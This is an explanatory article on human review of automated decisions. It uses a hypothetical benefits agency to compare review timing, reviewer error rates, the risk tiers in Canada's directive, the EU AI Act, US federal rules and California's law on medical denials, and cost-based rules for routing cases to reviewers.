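# Human Review of AI Decisions: Risk Tiers, Deadlines and Reviewer Consistency

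## What is human review of an AI decision?

Human review of an AI decision means that a person examines an AI system's output about a particular case and can change the result. The output may be a score, a recommendation or a finished decision. The case may be a loan application, a prescription or a claim for welfare benefits. Public bodies and companies use AI systems to handle large numbers of these cases, and lawmakers often permit this only if people review some of them. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of the law on people who work alongside algorithms, cites a survey that found more than forty government policies requiring human oversight or involvement.

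Human review is the part of human oversight that deals with single cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises EU institutions' use of personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. An engineer who retrains a model after its accuracy has slipped is overseeing it, but is not reviewing an individual decision.

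At a hypothetical benefits agency, an AI approves or denies 1,000 claims a day and gets 50 of them wrong. Some of these errors deny money to people who qualify, and others pay people who don't. The agency's reviewers examine AI outputs and decide whether they stand. They catch 60% of the wrong outputs they examine.

### When the person acts

The agency could have its reviewers step in at four points. With approval, a decision takes effect only after a reviewer signs it off. With monitoring, the AI's decisions go out without sign-off while a reviewer watches and can stop or change one. With review on request, a claimant asks for a person to look again at an adverse decision (one that denies, ends or reduces something a person wants or has a right to) after the agency has made it. In an audit, a reviewer checks a sample of finished cases, perhaps weeks afterwards.

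Approval and monitoring both involve a person looking at AI outputs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish them by what happens when the person does nothing. No decision is made without an approver, whereas a monitor can redirect a process that runs anyway. If all the agency's reviewers are absent for a day, approval yields no decisions and monitoring yields 1,000, 50 of them wrong. An influential scale of automation from 2000 puts the two on neighbouring steps: at one the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it acts unless the human vetoes in time. Baum and Laux argue that approval and monitoring differ in kind. The distinction doesn't depend on speed. If the agency holds a day's decisions overnight and reviewers go through them before release, a person still acts before anything takes effect.

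The timing of the review matters a good deal to the claimant. The EDPS considers oversight of a live system potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. Review on request can undo a wrong refusal, but only if the claimant asks, and only after they have gone without the money for a while. It also misses almost all wrongful payments, because hardly anyone appeals against money they should not have received.

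An audit can find both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, but it mostly benefits later claimants. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a small example of checking after the fact, in which tutors read records of students' chats with an AI and give structured feedback on its answers, which the students have already received. An auditor at the agency could reopen a wrongly refused claim, but an audit that samples files leaves most of them unchecked.

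People use the phrase "human in the loop" for all of these. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the phrase combines three traditions. In aviation the human's role is to prevent unintended harm, in autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to supply input for further training of the model. Crootof and colleagues apply the phrase to anyone who takes part in a single decision, including people whom other writers would place "on the loop". Baum and Laux reserve it for people without whom the process produces no decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. So a supplier's assurance that its product has a human in the loop doesn't establish whether anyone looks at a decision before it takes effect.

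Real systems often combine these arrangements. Utah is letting an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. Physicians review the AI's output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the first phase. The department's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) adds that the AI must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for a physician's review.

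Utah has also approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the pilot has three stages of physician review. In the Doctronic pilot, review loosens as the number of patients grows. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* instead proposes setting review arrangements in tiers according to the stakes, with a person kept in the loop for cases above a certain value or involving vulnerable people.

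### One claim, step by step

Suppose a hotel cleaner claims a housing benefit from the invented agency and declares an income of 900 a month. The tax records show 1,400, because a second employer has not yet reported that the cleaner's job there has ended. The AI refuses the claim.

That refusal is the AI output. The EDPS recommends that outputs come with a confidence score and a clear rationale, so that reviewers have something to judge. A routing rule then determines which outputs go to a person and which take effect directly. In an EDPS example similar to this claim, a welfare system should be able to identify a case where income records conflict with declared income, alert a human operator and hand over control when necessary. If designers don't build in a way to hand over, a system can register high uncertainty and still carry on.

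The agency has a process for human review, so the cleaner's claim joins the queue. The wait depends on the number of reviewers and the backlog of cases. Under an approval arrangement, the cleaner gets no answer until the review is finished.

Reviewing an AI's decisions can be dull and hurried work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about looking for the AI's weak spots, concentrating on borderline marks, or picking the tests that were pleasant to grade. These were four small workshops meant to gather design ideas, so they don't show how many errors such reviewers miss. Faas and colleagues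 also list four things a reviewer needs, drawn from earlier research: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which a tired or drunk reviewer lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly.

The reviewer might now let the refusal stand, or might phone the cleaner, learn that the second job has ended and grant the claim. Granting the claim would be an override, which is any decision that departs from the AI output. It would still be an override if the AI had been right to refuse the claim.

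Either way, the decision goes into a log. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises organisations to record and analyse every override. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers write down a reason even when they agree with the machine, which makes it harder to approve files without reading them.

The last step is a quality check, in which somebody re-examines a share of the logged decisions. The EDPS gives 10% as an example, which would be 100 files a day at the agency, and wants the sample to include both positive and negative outcomes. It also suggests regular tests with simulated anomalies. At the agency, managers could place seeded cases, which have a known right answer, in the queue to see whether reviewers notice the anomalies.

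Without a check of this kind, the agency can count its overrides but can't tell which were right. The check lets it estimate two rates for the AI outputs that reviewers see. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs they correct, and the false overturn rate is the share of correct outputs they wrongly change. Suppose the agency's reviewers see all 1,000 outputs, catch 60% of the wrong ones and wrongly change 2% of the correct ones.

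| AI output | Reviewers override it | Reviewers let it stand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Correct | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 49 | 951 | 1,000 |

Although the 49 overrides nearly match the 50 errors in number, only 30 of them correct an error, and the other 19 overturn correct outputs. Reviewers also miss 20 of the original errors, so 39 claims still end in the wrong decision, compared with 50 without review. Even a small false overturn rate adds many errors because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. If that rate rose above 30/950, or about 3.2%, reviewers would create more errors than they remove, even while catching 60% of the machine's.

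Both rates cover only the cases that reach a reviewer. If the routing rule sends just 25 of the 50 wrong outputs to review, the same reviewers correct 15 and the other 35 go out uncorrected.

It is hard to raise the catch rate without also raising the false overturn rate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats spotting bad outputs as a signal detection task, in which the person gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to act on. A reviewer who acts on weaker evidence will correct more errors but also overturn more sound decisions. Better cues, such as the phone call to the cleaner, can improve one rate without worsening the other. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it, lowers the catch rate.

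### What review is for

The obvious reason to employ a reviewer is to correct errors. Crootof and colleagues give the example of MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud and, if they did not respond, to start taking money from their wages and tax refunds, without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44% were still wrong. The two groups of cases may well have differed, so the gap does not reliably show how much the reviewers contributed, and 44% is itself a very high error rate. If a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the EDPS advises keeping it out of production until someone has dealt with the risks.

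Review can also bring in facts that the AI lacks, which matter when a case isn't typical. Crootof and colleagues imagine a system that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion if necessary. Its estimate would be wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. Similarly, the cleaner's lost job was not in the tax records, so a reviewer who only rereads what the AI had will probably refuse the claim again.

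Human review is also meant to ensure that somebody answers for the decision. Crootof and colleagues accept that it may be legitimate to hold the human responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A reviewer without these risks becoming what the researchers M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang called a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for an outcome they had no real means of changing.

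The argument from dignity is that letting a machine decide an important matter treats the person as an object. In its strong form, a human's involvement is itself a mark of respect. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker form easier to accept, in which the value lies in what the human does, such as weighing individual circumstances or letting the claimant argue back. A reviewer who glances at the file and clicks "agree" might satisfy the strong form but not the weak one. The law has its own tests of whether such a review is real. Crootof and colleagues also cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw decisions as less legitimate as AI's role in them grew, though the origin of the data affected their views far more.

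These aims call for different designs. If the agency only wants to reduce the number of wrong decisions, it should send reviewers the outputs most likely to be wrong, both grants and refusals, and have them form their own view before they see the AI's. Reviewers would not need to speak to claimants. To hear missing facts, the agency has to contact claimants, or at least make it easy for them to ask for a review and add evidence. Accountability requires a named reviewer with real authority and a log that includes reasons. An agency committed to dignity might have a person review every refusal, including the many where the AI is plainly right. If the false overturn rate were above the break-even point, the agency would then be accepting more errors for the sake of dignity.

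The powers a human reviewer needs depend on the reviewer's job. Crootof and colleagues say that a reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who justifies decisions needs to understand how the machine reached them but might not need the power to change them. They want lawmakers to specify the job, because otherwise nobody can design for it or tell whether the reviewer is succeeding. They thought the 2021 draft of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, combined different purposes. Its oversight rule aimed to reduce risks to health and safety, which involves correcting errors, and risks to fundamental rights, which also involves protecting dignity.

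## Which decisions must a human review?

Most laws concentrate human review on automated decisions that could do serious harm, and few require a person to look at every decision. Under the EDPS checklist for EU institutions, processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk needs formal, fail-safe oversight, while lower-risk processing may justify something lighter. Lawmakers apply this principle through risk tiers, which are classes of decisions or systems that each carry their own review requirement. They differ in what they sort into tiers. Canada scores each system, the EU mostly lists sensitive uses sector by sector, and California has a rule for health insurers that depends on the outcome of the individual case.

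### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since 2019. The government last amended it on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on adapting an American risk framework to Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

Canada's directive on automated decision-making covers administrative decisions, meaning those that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It applies even if the system only helps an officer decide. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says this includes a tool that summarises a client's file for an officer, and one that sorts applications by complexity using criteria the machine has worked out. A tool that only applies an age limit written in a regulation is not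 covered, because it doesn't replace anyone's judgement.

Before a department puts a system into use, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that produces a score. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees the directive, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
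|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions. Under "impact", departments state whether they could reverse a decision's effects, how long those effects could last, and how badly someone could be hurt if the system wrongly included or overlooked them. Under "algorithm", they state whether the method is a trade secret and whether it will keep learning in use. Other questions cover public scrutiny of the programme, the security classification of the data and the system's effect on the environment.

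Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, are about what the department has done to reduce the risks. Of these points, 10 are for consultation and 67 are for data quality, procedural fairness (such as audit trails and a way to challenge decisions) and privacy.

If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The risk score as a percentage of 169 then determines the level.

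| Level | Score | Typical effects of a decision | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | The system alone |
| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | A human makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A human makes the final decision |

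The last column follows the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which also requires specific points for human intervention before a decision at Levels III and IV. The draft amendments in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which preceded the June 2025 revision, keep the same division between lower and higher levels. People take part in quality assurance and can override the system at the lower levels, and review its outputs for accuracy and appropriateness at the higher ones. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal infrastructure for AI, cites the 2023 text and gives the same rule for the top two levels.

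The level affects other duties too. Under the draft, an assistant deputy minister can approve a system at Level I or II, but Level III needs approval from the deputy head of the department and Level IV from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. For human review, only the boundary between Levels II and III matters.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps prioritise employment insurance work describe one case below that boundary. The assessment, completed under an older version of the questionnaire, recorded a score of 30 and Level I, so the directive did not require direct human involvement in the system's decisions.

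### A system that scores 90

If the invented benefits agency were a Canadian department and its claims system scored 90 of 169 risk points (53%), the system would be at Level III. A human would then have to make the final decision on all 1,000 claims a day.

Now suppose the agency also earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over the 80% needed for a deduction. It deducts 15% from its 90 risk points, which leaves 76.5 points, or 45%. The system drops to Level II and may decide all 1,000 claims alone. With 61 mitigation points, it would have got no deduction. The same deduction drops any system with a risk score between about 86 and 99 points to Level II, so a system can start as high as 59% and still decide without a human.

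There is a reasonable case for some deduction for safeguards. Claimants face the risk that remains after the safeguards, and departments that get credit for safeguards have a reason to build them. Good data would reduce wrong refusals, and an easy appeal would shorten the time that a wrongly refused claimant goes without money.

But the agency can also earn points for measures that do little for someone like the hotel cleaner, who was wrongly refused because of an out-of-date tax record. A careful privacy assessment protects the cleaner's data but doesn't correct the refusal. The agency could even skip consultation and still qualify, since the remaining questions are worth 67 points. The questionnaire combines the points for all these measures, and a high enough total can remove the safeguard of a human decision, whether or not the measures protect people in the same way.

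The deduction also grows with the risk score, from 6 points for a system that scores 40 to 22.5 for one that scores 150. The deduction fits poorly with another rule on the same page, in which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that carrying out the measures the directive requires at each level does not change the level. A required safeguard therefore does not in itself earn a reduction, but a high total on the mitigation questions does.

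A better rule would let mitigation points reduce some of the paperwork but still require a human to make the decision, unless the department could show that its safeguards prevent wrong decisions or correct them quickly.

A second problem is that adding up many kinds of risk can let low scores for data and technology offset high scores for harm. The "impact" and "decision" areas together carry 60 points, or 36% of the total, so a system that scored the maximum in both and nothing elsewhere would only reach Level II. In practice, a system that decides about people will usually get points for using personal data and for other features. But even with the maximum in both areas, it needs about 26 of these other points to reach Level III, or about 40 if it qualifies for the deduction. Lawmakers could avoid this problem with an override, for instance by placing any system with irreversible effects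 at Level III or above regardless of its total.

### When nobody knows the answer

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the option with the lowest score if they don't know the answer to a question. The same instruction appears on an older Secretariat page, so the 2025 revision of the questionnaire didn't change it.

This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department that can't confirm a safeguard gets no credit for it. It has the opposite effect for the risk questions. If the benefits agency didn't know how long the harm from a wrong refusal lasts, it would have to answer as though the harm were brief. The agency has 90 points, so losing 6 would be enough to bring it to 84, just under 50%, and put it at Level II without any deduction for mitigation. A department that investigates less can therefore end up with a lower level than one that investigates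 thoroughly and finds problems.

The form handles some gaps better. On the question of whether the training data are biased, departments can answer "unsure" but must explain their answer. They must also publish their final assessments, so outsiders can at least see that gap. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design and must do so again before launch. A low provisional score for unknowns may be harmless at the design stage, but before launch it would be safer to assign the highest score or hold the system back until somebody finds the answer.

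Review by outside experts provides some protection against assigning a system the wrong level. The Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist*, in a version from December 2024, tells reviewers to check whether a department's documents support its answers and whether any discrepancies point to a different level. But the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires this review only for systems at Level II or above. A system placed at Level I because of unanswered questions therefore does not have to undergo the review that might have found them.

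*New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, an early Research Money article on the tool, reported criticism that a questionnaire may be a weak way to evaluate a system and that the impact score leaves room for interpretation.

The questionnaire doesn't apply to every system. According to the Government of Canada guide, the directive covers about 97 institutions but excludes the Canadian Armed Forces and the Canada Revenue Agency, which is exempt under its own statute. It also excludes national security systems, though the guide encourages them to comply where possible, and systems from before April 2020 unless a department has significantly modified them. Das and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 409 systems in Canada's first federal AI register, released in November 2025, and argue that such registers help define what the government is accountable for. The directive's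 scope also helps define this, because it excludes the Canada Revenue Agency's tax decisions whatever their score, even though a tax decision can cost someone as much as a benefits decision.

### The EU's high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act doesn't use points. A system becomes high-risk in one of two ways. The first concerns products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, lifts and machinery. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The second way is through a list in the Act's Annex III, which names uses in eight areas:

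- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including public benefits, credit and life and health insurance
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

The list includes systems that judge whether people qualify for public benefits, so the invented agency's claims system would be high-risk in the EU regardless of its error rate.

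The Act makes an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm. It covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, look for departures from earlier decision patterns, or prepare for an assessment that somebody else makes. A tool that sorts the agency's incoming documents into payslips and tenancy agreements could probably qualify. The exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people by using their personal data to evaluate things such as their behaviour or financial situation.

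The company that supplies the system makes this assessment and must document it. Suppliers have an interest in describing their products as preparatory, so the definition of "preparatory" matters. If the agency's AI recommends a refusal and an officer nearly always agrees, the recommendation effectively decides the case, even if it is called preparatory. The European Commission issued draft guidelines on classification in 2026 to help suppliers and users apply the tests.

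Article 14 requires the supplier, which the Act calls the provider, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the user to put in place, and the measures should suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

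Under Article 26, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

Neither article requires a person to review every decision. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system. The agency might let its AI issue all 1,000 decisions a day while a trained officer watches a dashboard, opens files that look odd and reverses some of the decisions. If the officer could do this effectively, it might well satisfy Article 14, even though no person would look at most claimants' files. Under Canada's Level III, the same agency would need a person to decide each claim. People who describe the AI Act as requiring a human in the loop often miss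 this difference.

Article 14 has one exception, for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Authorities are especially likely to use the technology in these areas.

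The word "separately" matters because a second checker catches many more false matches only if the two don't make the same mistakes. Suppose each checker rejects 60% of false matches. One checker alone would let 40% through. If two checkers err independently, both accept a false match only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. If the same blurry photographs fool both, or the second simply trusts the first, the figure stays close to 40%. The extra check also causes more true matches to be rejected. If each checker wrongly rejects 2% of them, and either can block a match, the pair reject almost 4%.

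None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for Annex III systems. Before the postponement, a Council of the EU report noted that an extension was under examination while the classification guidelines were still unfinished. The EU has since moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts some decisions made solely by machine, and *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (2024) explains that it requires human participation to be substantive.

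### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for US federal agencies' use of AI. The memorandum has a single upper tier, "high-impact AI", for uses where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. It lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, but whether a use qualifies depends on what the AI does in that particular process.

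The words "principal basis" make the American tier narrower than Canada's directive. If a federal benefits officer used an AI summary as a minor input, the use might fall outside the American tier, while Canada would still require an assessment. Agencies also have to judge for themselves how much a decision rests on the AI. A process chart may not show this, since an officer who officially weighs ten factors may in practice follow the AI's score.

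For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight suited to the use. People affected by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The memorandum therefore lets agencies choose between approval and monitoring, and relies on reviews requested by the people affected to deal with some mistakes.

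Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place, and must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably hinder critical operations. The memorandum doesn't bind state governments or private companies, so it would not have covered Michigan's MIDAS fraud system, which a state agency ran.

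### California's rule on medical denials

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, whether a human must make a health insurer's decision depends on its effect on the patient. Insurers often decide in advance whether a treatment is medically necessary and therefore whether they will pay for it. The law lets them use AI for this, but the AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision. The clinician must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

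This rule is more demanding than Article 14 in two ways. It requires a human to decide every case of the specified kind, and it describes the expertise that person needs and the evidence they must consider. An insurer can't comply just by having a capable supervisor who occasionally reverses a refusal. The rule covers all medical-necessity denials, including those for cheap treatments, so it doesn't require a risk score.

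The clinician requirement also has limits. It doesn't apply in the same way when an insurer refuses payment for a reason other than medical necessity, such as a policy exclusion or an incomplete form. If an AI decides which reason to give, it can therefore also determine whether a clinician sees the request. And because the rule is state law, it generally doesn't cover the many American employers that pay for their workers' care directly instead of buying insurance.

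### What each kind of tier misses

We can use the benefits agency to compare assigning a risk tier to a whole system with triggering review by the outcome of each decision. Suppose the AI refuses 300 of its 1,000 daily claims and grants 700. Of its 50 errors, 20 are wrong refusals and 30 are wrongful payments. As before, reviewers catch 60% of wrong outputs and wrongly change 2% of correct ones, for both grants and refusals.

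| Review rule | Reviews a day | Wrong refusals left | Wrongful payments left | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Canada's Level II) | 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Every claim (Canada's Level III) | 1,000 | 21 | 18 | 39 |
| Refusals only | 300 | 8 | 36 | 44 |

Reviewing every claim leaves the fewest errors overall, but about as many people are wrongly refused as with no review. Reviewers correct 12 of the AI's 20 wrong refusals, then wrongly refuse about 13 of the 670 people it had correctly approved. If they review only refusals, they can't make that second mistake, so wrong refusals fall to 8, with less than a third of the work. However, this also leads to about 6 more wrongful payments than no review, because reviewers overturn some correct refusals.

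Which result is better depends on how much worse it is to leave a qualifying family without rent money than to pay someone who doesn't qualify. SB 1120 reflects a similar judgement about medical care. A rule for releasing dangerous prisoners or certifying aircraft parts would probably need to focus on approvals, because a wrong approval does more damage than a wrong denial in those cases.

Outcome rules also miss harm that occurs before any outcome. An AI might put a claim at the back of the queue or select a claimant for a fraud investigation. Either step could leave the person without money for months, though neither is a refusal. SB 1120 partly addresses this by covering delays, and Canada's directive by covering systems that sort applications or score people.

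If the tier is set for a whole system, the agency knows before launch what approvals and staff it needs, and the public can read the assessment. But very different decisions then get the same tier. A refusal that leads to the hotel cleaner's eviction is treated the same as a small change to somebody's monthly payment. Near a threshold, a few points on the questionnaire determine whether people decide all the claims or none.

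A list of sectors is simpler to apply than a risk score, and harder to escape by adjusting the numbers. But it can leave out decisions with serious consequences. The AI Act names life and health insurance but not home insurance, so an AI that rejects a family's claim after a flood isn't high-risk on that ground, even if the family loses more than it would from a refused benefit. Listed systems carry the same basic duties even when their stakes are quite different, although Article 14 lets the oversight measures vary with the risk. Lawmakers also have to amend the list as new uses appear.

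The American "principal basis" test avoids a fixed list of sectors but requires each agency to assess how much it relies on its own AI. Agencies that rely on AI most heavily without noticing are the most likely to misjudge this.

Rules can combine these approaches, as Canada's 2024 draft does for explanations. From Level II upwards, a department must give the client a detailed explanation of any decision that denies a benefit or service. If the draft required human review for the same decisions, the benefits agency could let its Level II system issue the 700 grants while a person decided the 300 refusals. The agency would still have to decide which grants, if any, a person should review.

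## Which individual cases should go to a reviewer?

If the benefits agency may let its AI decide some claims alone, it needs a routing rule to choose which claims a person will see. The rule can select claims where the AI is unsure, where a mistake would do a lot of harm, or where reviewers do better than the AI. It can also select claims at random. An agency will usually need more than one of these methods, because the AI is sometimes confident and wrong.

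### What a review is worth

A review is worth doing if the harm it prevents, on average, exceeds what it costs. That average depends on how likely the output is to be wrong, how likely the reviewer is to correct it, and how much harm the error would do. So the agency should review a claim when:

probability of error × catch rate × harm > cost of review

Suppose a review costs $10 and reviewers catch 60% of the wrong outputs they see. If a wrong decision does $500 of harm, reviewing a wrong output saves 0.6 × $500 = $300 on average. A review is then worth its cost when the chance that the output is wrong is above 10/300, or 3.3%. If a wrong decision does $5,000 of harm, the threshold falls to 0.33%. This calculation leaves out correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn, which would raise both thresholds.

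Under the rule, neither confidence nor stakes alone is enough to decide which cases go to a reviewer. A refusal that could lead to an eviction might do $5,000 of harm, so a review is worth $30 even if the chance of error is only 1%. Reviewing a $100 adjustment with a 5% chance of error is worth only $3. Routing by confidence alone would send the adjustment to a reviewer first.

Someone has to put a price on the harm, which is hard for an eviction. But an agency that doesn't name a figure still implies one when it decides which cases to review. If it won't spend $10 to review a refusal that has a 1% chance of being wrong, and its reviewers catch 60% of errors, it is valuing the harm of a wrong refusal at less than about $1,700. Where the law requires a person to decide, as at Canada's Level III, the agency has to review the claim regardless of the calculation.

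The agency usually estimates the chance of error from the AI's confidence score, but a score of 97% doesn't necessarily mean a 3% chance of error. The agency has to check the scores against past cases. If claims scored at 97% were wrong 3% of the time, and the error rates at other scores match too, the scores are calibrated. If those claims were wrong 10% of the time, a routing rule based on the score will miss many claims that deserve a review. Scores can also become less calibrated when the benefit rules or the mix of claimants change.

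### The 200 least certain claims

Suppose the 200 claims with the lowest confidence scores contain 35 of the AI's 50 daily errors. The table compares reviewing those claims with reviewing the rest, assuming each review costs $10 and reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the claims they review.

| Claims reviewed | Errors among them | Errors corrected | Cost | Cost per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
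| 200 least certain | 35 | 21 | $2,000 | $95 |
| Other 800 | 15 | 9 | $8,000 | $889 |
| All 1,000 | 50 | 30 | $10,000 | $333 |

Reviewing every claim corrects 30 errors instead of 21 but takes five times the work. If an error does $500 of harm, reviewing the other 800 claims isn't worthwhile, because the agency spends $8,000 to prevent $4,500 of harm. The average of $333 per correction in the bottom row is still below $500 because it includes the claims where corrections cost less. If an error does $5,000 of harm, reviewing those 800 claims prevents $45,000 of harm and is clearly worth the money.

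The cut-off of 200 is arbitrary. The other 800 claims are wrong 1.9% of the time on average, but the error rate among the least certain of them may well be above the 3.3% threshold. The agency should keep adding claims in order of expected benefit until the next review is no longer worth $10, or until its reviewers run out of time.

These figures also depend on reviewers working as well on 1,000 claims as on 200. If the larger load made them careless and their catch rate fell below 42%, reviewing every claim would correct fewer than 21 errors, a worse result than reviewing 200 claims, and would cost the agency five times as much.

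### Learning to defer

Reviewers often find the same cases hard as the AI does, so they may not do well on the cases that confidence routing sends them. Suppose the AI gets 20% of self-employed people's claims wrong because their income varies, and reviewers get 25% wrong. For people who have just left a job, the AI gets 10% wrong, but reviewers get only 3% wrong because they phone the former employer. Confidence routing would probably send the self-employed claims first, which would add 5 errors for every 100 claims reviewed. Sending reviewers 100 claims from people who have just left a job would instead prevent 7 errors.

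Computer scientists call training a model to make this comparison "learning to defer". The model trains on past cases for which the agency has the AI's output, a reviewer's decision and the right answer. It learns to predict whether the AI or the reviewer is more likely to be right about a new case, and it sends the case to the reviewer only if that is likely to help. Developers can train this model separately or together with the AI that decides the cases. Joint training can improve the AI's accuracy on the cases it will keep at the expense of its accuracy on those it will hand over. In the cost rule, learning to defer replaces the fixed 60% catch rate with an estimate for each kind of case and accounts for the reviewers' own errors.

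The main difficulty is getting the data. An agency rarely knows the right answer to an old claim, and a reviewer's decision is a poor substitute, because a model trained to treat reviewers as correct can't learn where they go wrong. If reviewers have only seen claims the AI was uncertain about, the agency also has no data on how they would do on claims where it was confident. The model also learns the habits of the reviewers it was trained on, so its predictions may no longer hold after half of them leave or the agency doubles their workload.

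### Confident errors and the random sample

In the worked example, the 800 claims that no reviewer sees include 15 errors a day. An AI's confidence depends on the information it has, so it can be confidently wrong if that information is wrong. The hotel cleaner's claim contained a visible conflict between the declared income and the tax records, which a routing rule could look for. If the claim form had copied its income figure from the tax records, the two would have matched, and the AI could have refused the claim with high confidence. Such faults tend to repeat. If the software misreads one employer's payslips, it may make the same confident mistake about everyone who works there.

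Raising the confidence threshold slightly would send reviewers a few more claims, but not these cases. The agency also needs to review a random sample of the 800 claims. Under the cost rule, reviewing one of these claims isn't worth the cost when an error causes $500 of harm, because the claim's 1.9% chance of error is below the 3.3% threshold. The agency is paying mainly to learn how often the AI is wrong when its confidence score is high. It can use this information to recalibrate the scores, find a faulty data feed and train a deferral model.

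If a random sample of n claims contains no errors, the agency can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 3/n. If the true error rate is p, the chance that all n claims are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when n × p is about 3.

If 100 sampled cases contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 3%, or 24 errors a day among the 800 claims. With 300 such cases it is 1%, or 8 errors a day. A small sample can easily be falsely reassuring, since at the agency's true rate of 1.9%, a sample of 100 would contain no errors about 15% of the time. If the agency checked 20 random claims a day, it would reach 300 in 15 working days, at a cost of $3,000.

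The 3/n rule holds only if checkers notice every error in the sample. If they catch only 60%, finding no errors in n cases puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 5/n, so 300 apparently clean cases support a limit of 1.7% instead of 1%. It therefore makes sense to spend longer on a sampled case than on an ordinary review, for instance by contacting the claimant even when the file looks fine.

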